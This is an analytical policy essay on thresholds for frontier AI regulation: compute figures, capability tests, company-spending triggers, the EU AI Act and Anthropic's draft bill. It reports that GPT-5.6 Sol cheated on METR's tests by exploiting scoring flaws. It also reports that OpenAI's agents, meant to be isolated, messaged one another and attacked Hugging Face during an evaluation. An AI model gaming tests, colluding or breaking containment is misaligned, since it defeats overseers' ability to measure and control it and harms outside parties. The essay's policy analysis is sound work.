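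Finally, training compute tracks spending. Heim and Koessler estimated that the chip time for 10^26 operations cost about 70 million dollars in 2024, and for 10^25 about 7 million. They assumed cheap rental and left out staff and experiments, so real projects cost more. Belfield expects only a handful of companies to attempt the largest runs, each once or twice a year, and expects compliance to be a small fraction of the cost. The argument is more convincing for the American threshold of 10^26 than for the European one of 10^25, because a well-funded start-up can find 7 million dollars.

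### What a threshold should decide

Heim and Koessler say a compute threshold should let regulators identify which models might cause large-scale harm and make companies spend enough on finding out whether their models will. Exceeding the threshold can therefore trigger a notification, tests of the model and a risk assessment.

A compute threshold should not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. Under this scheme, a developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to test whether the model helps people make biological weapons. If it does, the developer might have to restrict access to it, but the compute total alone would not justify restrictions.

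They make an exception for precautions that can't wait for test results, such as protecting the weights from theft during a large training run, but they would let the developer relax these later if the model turns out to be harmless. This reflects a general rule that a crude measure should trigger light, reversible duties, and that regulators should keep burdensome, lasting ones for measures that track risk more closely.

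Most AI law in this scheme would not depend on training compute. A biased hiring tool does the same damage whether its developer used 10^21 or 10^26 FLOP, so hiring rules should apply according to how a tool is used. Copyright duties should cover all general-purpose models, and liability for harm should cover everyone.

Regulators in other fields already work in two stages. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. The threshold determines when the company and the regulator must start looking for risks, though a platform does not suddenly become dangerous when it reaches that size.

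### Legal certainty

The lawyers' case for a compute threshold is that a number is easier to apply than a descriptive term. In October 2023 the leaders of the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems". A company with the eighth-best model in the world can't be sure whether the code covers it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a compute threshold could clarify wording like this. The company could then tell from its training plan whether it was covered.

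Capability tests give less certainty than a compute threshold. Two competent evaluators may use different methods and reach different results, and a small difference could decide whether the law applies. The company would also have to pay for the training run before finding out. The article argues that compute could help even where no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, for example, a court might treat the scale of training as one factor in deciding whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. This is speculative, and the article cites no court that has done it.

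Compute estimates are rough, so a developer close to a threshold will still be uncertain which side it is on. But its disputes with the regulator will be about utilisation rates and token counts, which more data can settle, whereas a dispute about what "advanced" means could last until a court ruled on it.

### One provider under the AI Act

The EU AI Act combines a compute threshold with a capability standard. Article 51 applies the systemic-risk rules to models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On its own, that definition would be as vague as the G7's. But the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which gives providers a definite test. A provider that disagrees with the result can argue that its model lacks those capabilities.

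Suppose a company in Lyon plans a general-purpose model focused on Europe's smaller languages. It expects to use 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for post-training, for a total of 1.6 × 10^25. It completes this estimate on 1 March and plans to start a 90-day pre-training run on 1 April.

The company now knows that it will pass the threshold, so it has until 15 March to notify the Commission. It expects its model to be well behind the leading ones, because text in small languages is scarce and it will have to repeat much of its data. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the company argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but it has to submit its arguments with the notification.

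The company bears the burden of proof. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will use. Officials will compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and consider how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The company's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

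The company could instead concede that the model is among the most advanced and argue that it is safe for some other reason. This option is limited because the Commission won't accept safeguards as grounds for exemption. Promising to filter dangerous requests therefore doesn't help the company win an exemption, though the filters count later as part of its duty to reduce risk.

If officials intend to reject the arguments, they must first send a draft decision, let the company respond and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the company's duties apply even while the decision is pending. At a steady pace, pre-training passes 10^25 FLOP in early June. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that from then on the company has to evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and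 protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties never start if the Commission accepts the arguments in May, but the company has to comply from June to August if the Commission accepts them in August.

Acceptance isn't final either. If the company later adds reinforcement learning that makes the model much better at programming, it must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. The Commission can also designate the model on other grounds. If the company had not notified the Commission in March, the Commission could have designated the model anyway and fined the company.

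The weak point in this procedure is that the company has to describe in March the abilities of a model it will start training in April, so its main evidence is a forecast. Heim and Koessler consider capability forecasts highly unreliable, which is one of their reasons for starting with compute. They also envisage providers leaving the regime once tests have shown their models to be harmless. But Article 52 allows reassessment, after six months, only for models the Commission has designated under the annex criteria. A company whose model was covered by the presumption, and whose argument against it was rejected, has no express right to return with actual test results.

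The AI Act also uses the threshold as more than a filter, since a provider whose model exceeds it must reduce risks and secure the model as well as test it. Heim and Koessler think this fits their scheme if the Code of Practice bases the safeguards on the test results. A weak model just above 10^25 FLOP would then need little beyond testing.

The American state laws have no equivalent of this procedure. They treat any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, even if its developer can show that it performs badly. This rule is simpler, and it does little harm when the duties consist mainly of publishing documents, because a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a disappointing model can afford to publish a report on it. The annual audit in the Illinois law is harder to justify by training compute alone.

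### Which premises the argument needs

Some of the advantages that Heim and Koessler list, such as precision, are useful but not essential. They don't think the exact counting method matters much, because the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. At that rate, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth.

The link between compute and money isn't essential either, and it weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, their figure of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP would have fallen to about $3.5 million by 2026. A legislature can protect small companies directly with a revenue test, as the three states have done. The AI Act has no such test, so its protection of small companies depends more on the price of chips.

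The filter can also be useful when many of the models above the threshold are harmless. Suppose there are 1,000 general-purpose models, 20 of them dangerous, and 50 exceed the threshold. If those 50 include 19 of the dangerous models, developers examine 31 harmless models and the filter misses one dangerous model. That is a good result if examinations are cheap. But if the 50 include only ten of the dangerous models, the filter misses the other ten, and better tests won't catch them because nobody has to test the 950 models below the threshold.

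The argument for using compute as a first filter requires that few dangerous models be trained with little compute. It doesn't matter much if many models trained with a lot of compute are harmless.

Where to put the threshold depends on which error a legislature fears more. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier, meaning the most advanced existing models, at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. The European threshold was at the bottom of that range and the American one at the top. Two more years of fourfold annual growth would have moved the range up to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27, leaving both thresholds below it. As the frontier moves up, a fixed threshold catches more models that are far less advanced than the leading ones. Unless the Commission raises the European threshold, this should make it easier for the Lyon company to win its argument and harder to take the word "exceptionally"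 literally.

Algorithmic progress has the opposite effect, because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If so, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in two and a half years. Heim and Koessler describe this as natural progress rather than evasion. That is fair to developers, but it doesn't help a regulator, because the capable model ends up below the threshold either way. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or the scaling laws began to fail.

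The Commission's power to designate general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP is a partial remedy. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, but someone has to notice the model first, and its provider has no duty to report it to the Commission.

That power doesn't extend to specialised models, some of which are dangerous with very little compute. Researchers set MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a great many laboratories.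 They doubt that compute is the right measure for such tools and rely on other regulation for them, but the state frontier laws contain none.

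## The case for judging models by what they can do

Lawmakers who worry about models that can help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid could base the law on those abilities instead of on training compute. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built on layers of proxies easily drift from their purpose. A capability test removes one of those layers. The drafters of the EU AI Act accepted the link between capability and risk, since *Recital 111* traces systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities".

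Hooker (2024) made an early version of this case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, when she was head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. She mainly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for anyone to know where a fixed threshold belongs. She found no justification for 10^26 in Biden's order or for 10^25 in the AI Act. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, do grow with a model's size, but they appear in models far below either threshold. No deployed model met the American threshold when she wrote, so it was a precaution against abilities that nobody had yet seen, and she argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

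Hooker's evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones on a public leaderboard. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and Cohere's own Aya 23 beat BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear, because they are based on parameters rather than compute. Developers often train small models on far more text, so the gap in compute is narrower than the gap in size. The leaderboard also measures general ability rather than how dangerous a model is.

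She recommends that the threshold move automatically to a set percentile of the models released that year, and that it apply to an index of several measures instead of to compute alone. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* made similar recommendations to policymakers. In a year with 200 releases, a law covering the top 5% would apply to ten models, whether or not any of them was dangerous. If small developers released another 400 minor models that year, it would apply to 30. A company that released a model in March couldn't be sure of its rank until December.

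### A definition that CAISI would maintain

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to define frontier models by their capabilities. CAISI, the federal body for testing and standards on advanced AI, would consult the private sector, tie the definition to the catastrophic risks that frontier AI laws address, and update it regularly. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would instead copy the states' threshold of 10^26 operations.

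Maldonado thinks this threshold will soon cover too many models. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and she cites Epoch AI's projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She also thinks it will miss some models that matter, because a developer can derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers can do this through distillation or through pruning, which removes the parts of a model that contribute least.

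Congress would have to word the instruction to CAISI carefully. Until 2024, American courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright*, and *Legal Considerations* illustrates the effect with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small, and the department won because the court deferred to it. A court today would decide for itself which definition fits the statute better. CAISI would therefore need explicit authority to define frontier models, and authority only to update a compute figure might not let it switch to capability tests.

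Maldonado also wants the definition to follow dangerous capabilities and the category to stay small and close to the technological frontier, but these aims can conflict. If one model could guide a non-expert through making a chemical weapon in 2026, and 50 models could do so by 2028, a definition based on danger would cover all 50. One based on the frontier might cover only the best five, even though the other 45 would be as dangerous as the first model was.

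Under the AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities only if it at least matches the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that many far less advanced models can cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination. The first definition in Biden's order instead named dangerous tasks and depended on whether a model performed well at them.

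The danger-based definition better suits a law meant to prevent catastrophes. Defining models by comparison with the frontier makes more sense if the purpose is to examine what nobody understands yet. *Legal Considerations* compares the latter approach with American chemicals law, which treats a substance as new, and restricts its manufacture, until it is on an official inventory. A model would likewise leave the frontier category once regulators understood it. But someone would still have to decide which models were unfamiliar, probably using compute or test scores.

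### What the AI Act allows below 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act already lets capability override compute, because 10^25 FLOP is only a presumption under Article 51. Read literally, Article 52 requires the provider of a highly capable model below that figure to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model qualifies. But compute is the only part of the test with a numerical threshold, so a provider at 6 × 10^24 FLOP that has never compared its model with the leading ones can truthfully say it doesn't know whether the model qualifies.

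The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, three of these criteria still measure what went into the model: the number of parameters, the dataset and the training compute, which officials may infer from cost, time or energy use.

The criteria have no fixed weights. The AI Act's recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an overall assessment. The European Commission's FAQ adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that can work unaided for hours with a web browser and a programming environment would be a plausible candidate for designation.

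Officials have some ways to find such a model. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated a pool of experts who developed methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risk. The scientific panel, whose alerts can start a designation, has 60 independent members and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents from providers and run its own evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August, some about model safety, security and independent external evaluation.

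The Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its capabilities by December 2026. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should become public, though the Commission may protect trade secrets. Until it designates such a model, providers can only guess how it will weigh a high benchmark score against a low compute total.

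### ESM3, a biology model at 10^24 FLOP

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies some information about a protein, such as part of its amino acid sequence, its shape or its function, and the model fills in the rest. Biologists can use it to design new proteins and compare thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The 7 billion and 98 billion parameter versions are available only through the company's service, which includes safety filtering.

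In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3 should carry the AI Act's systemic-risk duties. They used a seven-step model of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: design, building, learning from tests, and weaponisation. They ran no experiments and describe these ratings as subjective. They also cite researchers who think that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

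Qureshi and colleagues give a training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. The formula 6 × P × D gives only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass over that data with the smallest version, so EvolutionaryScale would have had to train it on the whole dataset about 165 times to reach 1.07 × 10^24. The 98-billion-parameter version would need fewer than three passes. The correction matters because the smallest version, which anyone can copy, probably falls well below even the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models, and the version at 10^24 already has filters.

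Neither version of ESM3 comes near 10^25 FLOP, so designation would need a Commission decision. The first obstacle is that the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Under its guidelines, the two signs of such a model are training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, so it lacks the second sign. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as examples outside the category.

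The Act itself leaves more room than the guidelines to classify ESM3 as general-purpose. One recital treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has more. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, which suggests that the drafters had biology in mind. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to read "general-purpose" broadly enough to include many different tasks within biology, designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines to match, none of which requires new legislation.

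Qureshi and colleagues give less attention to a second obstacle. They treat help with making weapons as a high-impact capability, but the Act defines that term by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues think the Annex XIII criteria remain tied to the same comparison. ESM3 can't write a program or answer a question in English, so the Commission would probably have to rely on the words "or an impact" in Article 51 and argue that the model's effect on biological risk is equivalent, even though its abilities are much narrower.

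Qureshi and colleagues also mention amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model that isn't general-purpose. That would take years, but it would be cleaner than broadening the definition of "general-purpose". If a range of tasks within one science were enough to meet the definition, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and floods might qualify too, and its developer would have to write a copyright policy with no benefit to public safety.

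### OpenAI's use of a capability trigger

Some AI companies already tie their precautions to capability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on severe risks, has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. A model would be Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

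On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model was at this level, and it had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. The company limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the version it began releasing on 3 September refuses advanced cyber requests.

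A compute total might have given OpenAI a reason to examine Astra, but not to restrict help with hacking while leaving other uses open. The best practical argument for capability triggers is that they indicate which safeguard a model needs.

Astra also illustrates Belfield's point about timing, since OpenAI classified the model only after it existed. A law that used only this kind of trigger could control release well enough but would do little to control training.

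OpenAI also wrote the definition, tested the model and decided the result. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety evaluation depends on decisions that companies don't have to disclose as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. A statute based on capability would need something similar. Otherwise, if two companies had equally dangerous models, the statute could regulate only the company that tested more thoroughly.

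### One model, three measurements

METR, a research organisation that tests how well models carry out long tasks, publishes the kind of measure that a legislature might want to use, called the 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

In June 2026 METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs the model cheated, which means it exploited a weakness in the test to pass without doing the task as intended. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not regard the figures as robust. Its current tasks also can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three results were above that limit.

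If a statute covered every model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the lowest of the three figures and covered under the other two. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the Commission expects compute estimates to be within 30%. Unless the statute specified how to score cheating, OpenAI could choose the method that kept its model exempt, and a regulator would struggle to show that the choice was wrong.

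Specifying the method would settle the dispute but create an odd incentive. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more scores lower and may escape the law, even though a tendency to cheat is a reason to examine it more closely. If cheating counts as success, the law treats a model as able to do a week's work when it may only have found a fault in the scoring software.

The legislature could set the threshold lower, where the test still works. If it were eight hours, all three results for GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed it. As models improved, more of them would pass eight hours, and the threshold would no longer separate the leading few from the rest. That would defeat the purpose of a law aimed at the frontier, but not of one aimed at a fixed level of danger. Even for the second kind of law, a time horizon doesn't measure a model's knowledge of virology.

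A model's weights also don't determine a single level of capability that a test can measure. Hooker points out that extra computation while a model is answering can change its risk considerably without adding to its training compute. That counts against compute thresholds, but it also complicates capability tests. A model that fails a task in ten minutes may pass it when given ten hours and a set of software tools. A statute would have to specify how much time and help the evaluator must give the model, and a customer with a larger budget might later get better results from it than the evaluator did.

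### Writing a law around uncertain tests

A legislature could allow for the uncertainty by using a range instead of a single figure, but it would have to decide which end of the range counts. If a model is covered when the top of its range exceeds the threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol is covered at 40 hours, and its developer has a reason to pay for better tests that might narrow the range. If only the bottom counts, poor testing helps the developer. OpenAI took the more cautious approach with Astra in August, when it tightened controls because it could not rule out the Critical level. The drawback of this approach is that harmless models will face extra duties whenever the tests are bad.

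Using several tests, as Hooker's index does, would make the result less dependent on a fault in one of them. But how a regulator combines the scores matters. If a model scores 95 out of 100 on a test of cyberattack and 20 on tests of biology, chemistry and autonomy, its average is about 39, and a threshold of 50 would miss it. A rule that covers any model scoring above 80 on a single test would catch it. Such a rule would also cover more models by mistake, since each added test is another chance of a false alarm. Using several tests also doesn't help much against a model that cheats on all of them.

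Some of these problems call for expert judgement. A panel could read the records of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, see which successes were genuine and ask for more tests where the results were unclear. The AI Act allows this through its scientific panel and the overall assessment under Annex XIII. But a provider can't predict the outcome from its training plan, and a company that disagrees may challenge the decision in court. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a handful of models a year, but no regulator would have the staff to review hundreds, and Hooker herself describes a severe shortage of technical expertise in government.

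It is hard to regulate models by capability without also using compute. A law based only on capability covers a model only once somebody has tested it, so either every developer must run the tests or the law must use a cheaper measure to select the models worth testing. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* calls the debate over which kind of threshold is better "misguided", since it describes capability thresholds as a supplement that may become more important as tests improve. It also calls for more research on combining compute with evaluations or with the number of users. Such a combination works worst for models like ESM3, which were trained with too little compute to attract attention and have dangers that only a specialist would think to test for.

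## The case for regulating large companies rather than models

Compute thresholds and capability tests both select models to regulate. Lawmakers could select companies instead, on the grounds that much of the danger depends on how a developer works. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They want a frontier AI law to apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research or computing, and they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

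### Risks outside any one model

If a company discovers a far more efficient way to train models and guards the secret badly, a foreign government could steal it and train powerful models of its own. No rule about the company's own models would prevent this. Ball and Ramakrishnan give similar examples, such as an employee who sabotages the systems that monitor safety, or a board that quietly abolishes an internal check on risky decisions.

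Some dangers come from combining models. A developer might have one model that works very well without supervision for long periods but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a much weaker one trained on unpublished data about pathogens. An evaluator who tests them separately might pass both, but someone inside the company could use them together. The weaker model might also fall below any compute threshold.

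Internal use matters too, because a developer can run a model for months before releasing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. The harm depended on how OpenAI ran and contained its tests, so a law that applied only at release would have come too late.

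Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, which works because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its controls fail, so many banking rules depend on the bank's size. Lawfare describes a related proposal for a self-regulatory organisation, of a kind common in American finance, whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

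The comparison with banks fits a model that customers use through the developer's own service, since the developer can change its safeguards or connect it to new tools at any time. It fits open-weight models less well, because the developer's later conduct makes little difference to what people do with weights they have already downloaded.

Regulating companies would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models, so a duty to publish a report with each new one requires a line between a new model and a minor update. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and disclose big decisions between those reports.

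### A trigger based on spending

Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They also think legislators without technical training will find spending easier to understand.

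Spending is hard to measure, though. Suppose a company spends $900 million on AI researchers and training, and another $400 million on chips that serve customers during the day and run experiments at night. If its accountants assign the whole chip cost to customer service, the company is below the threshold. If they assign half to research, the total is $1.1 billion and the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds for raising this kind of question, but their own trigger raises it too.

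The sample clause also counts only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities comparable to typical human cognition. This sensibly excludes a carmaker's work on driving software, but a company could argue for years about whether its research had such an aim. Supporters of compute thresholds want to avoid this sort of dispute.

A company might also try to avoid regulation by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that this would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The state laws address the problem by including affiliates in the revenue test.

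### Four kinds of threshold

The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 was more sceptical of company-based triggers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts thresholds into four kinds and matches each to an example from another field.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Precedent | When a developer can know |
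|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Firms with ten employees or fewer can skip some workplace injury records | At any time |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Factories need a permit above a set tonnage of pollution | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Limit on lead in children's products | After development |
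| The impact | Number of commercial users | EU duties for platforms with 45 million users | After release |

One recommendation is that lawmakers choose a threshold measure that matches the purpose of the law. Revenue or head count suits a legislature that wants to spare start-ups, while test results suit one worried about misuse. Lawmakers should then ask how early a developer can know the figure, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it.

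Revenue does well on the last two questions, because accountants have standard ways to measure it and auditors check it. It does less well on timing, because the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027 doesn't take on the heavier duties until 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger reacts sooner because it includes planned spending.

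Bommasani and colleagues consider generic developer-level thresholds undesirable for now. They argue that small organisations can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by head count. The same thresholds could also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

This warning is about customary measures of company size that don't account for the particulars of the AI industry. The first objection still applies to a test based on AI research spending, but the second largely doesn't, because the test leaves out the rest of the business.

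### How the states combine the tests

California, New York and Illinois use the 10^26 threshold to bring a developer under the law and the $500 million revenue test to decide how much it must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such hybrids a sensible intermediate step. A law can use a model to identify a company and then regulate how the whole company behaves.

The state laws only partly take the approach of regulating companies rather than models. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover its internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. These are matters of company conduct, but the framework applies to the developer's frontier models, so a weaker model that becomes dangerous in combination with a stronger one could still be overlooked.

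The revenue test is meant to protect small companies, and it does little to measure danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his company supported the test in California to protect start-ups. He describes SB 53 as exempting every company with revenue below $500 million, but smaller frontier developers still have the basic duties.

New York's original test, which was whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, was a weaker way of separating large developers from small ones. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so a developer of any size could exceed the threshold with its second such run. However, New York seems to have dropped the test mainly for consistency with California, which lets a company operating in both states use one test.

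The change created a gap that a spending test would close. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no product to sell could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under the old test, its spending on compute would have made it a large developer. It now has only the basic duties because it has no revenue, even though it may be doing the most ambitious research in the industry.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

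In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for federal rules that combine a compute threshold with financial ones. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked its scope the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he put the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP and predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*,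 he said the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models and would favour better-funded laboratories.

Whether he is right depends on whether the bill includes the money tests, which it probably does. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the proposals in the June framework. That evidence is indirect, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the money tests to the framework rather than the bill.

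If the draft follows the framework, Sacks's claim is wrong about most start-ups. A start-up with $50 million in revenue might spend $200 million on research and train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It would have basic duties under the state laws but none under Anthropic's rule, even though that rule has a lower compute threshold. If the draft had no financial thresholds, Sacks would have a better case, because training at 10^25 FLOP keeps getting cheaper. Even then, "most of Silicon Valley" would be an exaggeration, since most start-ups build products on other companies' models and don't train models that large.

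A start-up could eventually cross a $500 million revenue threshold. One with $50 million in AI revenue that doubles every year would do so during its fourth year of growth. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting such a test, but the coding company Cursor, founded in 2022, said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. A company that large would no longer need protection as a small business, so the possibility that start-ups will cross the threshold is a weak objection to the rule.

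The framework also calls for officials to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually base them on capability instead of compute, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These changes could keep the compute threshold closer to the frontier or extend the rules to smaller companies whose models are dangerous. A competing federal draft, described in *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, keeps the states' figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

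### The objections from safety advocates

Safety advocates mostly objected to the bill's enforcement powers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent, with more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

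Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer. The evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects this would lead them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. The bill would also override much of the state frontier AI laws without giving the department power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models.

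The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected further criticism in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that it would make dangerous models harder to stop than under existing law, because state courts would lose their power to suspend them. Bullock was milder and called the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the main House bill. He thought limits on emergency powers might make sense for someone who didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic has some reason for distrust. CNA reports that Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

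Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement that appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said a court could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, and developers would have to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. These provisions address the risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan emphasise.

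Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use but objected that the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything, because it caused neither $1 billion in damage nor 50 deaths. If Cimino's description is accurate, OpenAI would have had to report the attack, though the government would have struggled to block a model on that evidence alone. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the clause that overrides state law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

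### A small firm and a rich one

A firm with $20 million in revenue could distil a strong model from a leading one, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP and a few million dollars. The firm would fall outside the state laws, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause and Anthropic's framework. New York's original law had a clause on distilled models, but it wouldn't have covered this firm either, because the firm wouldn't have spent $100 million on compute. None of these rules would require the firm to find out whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

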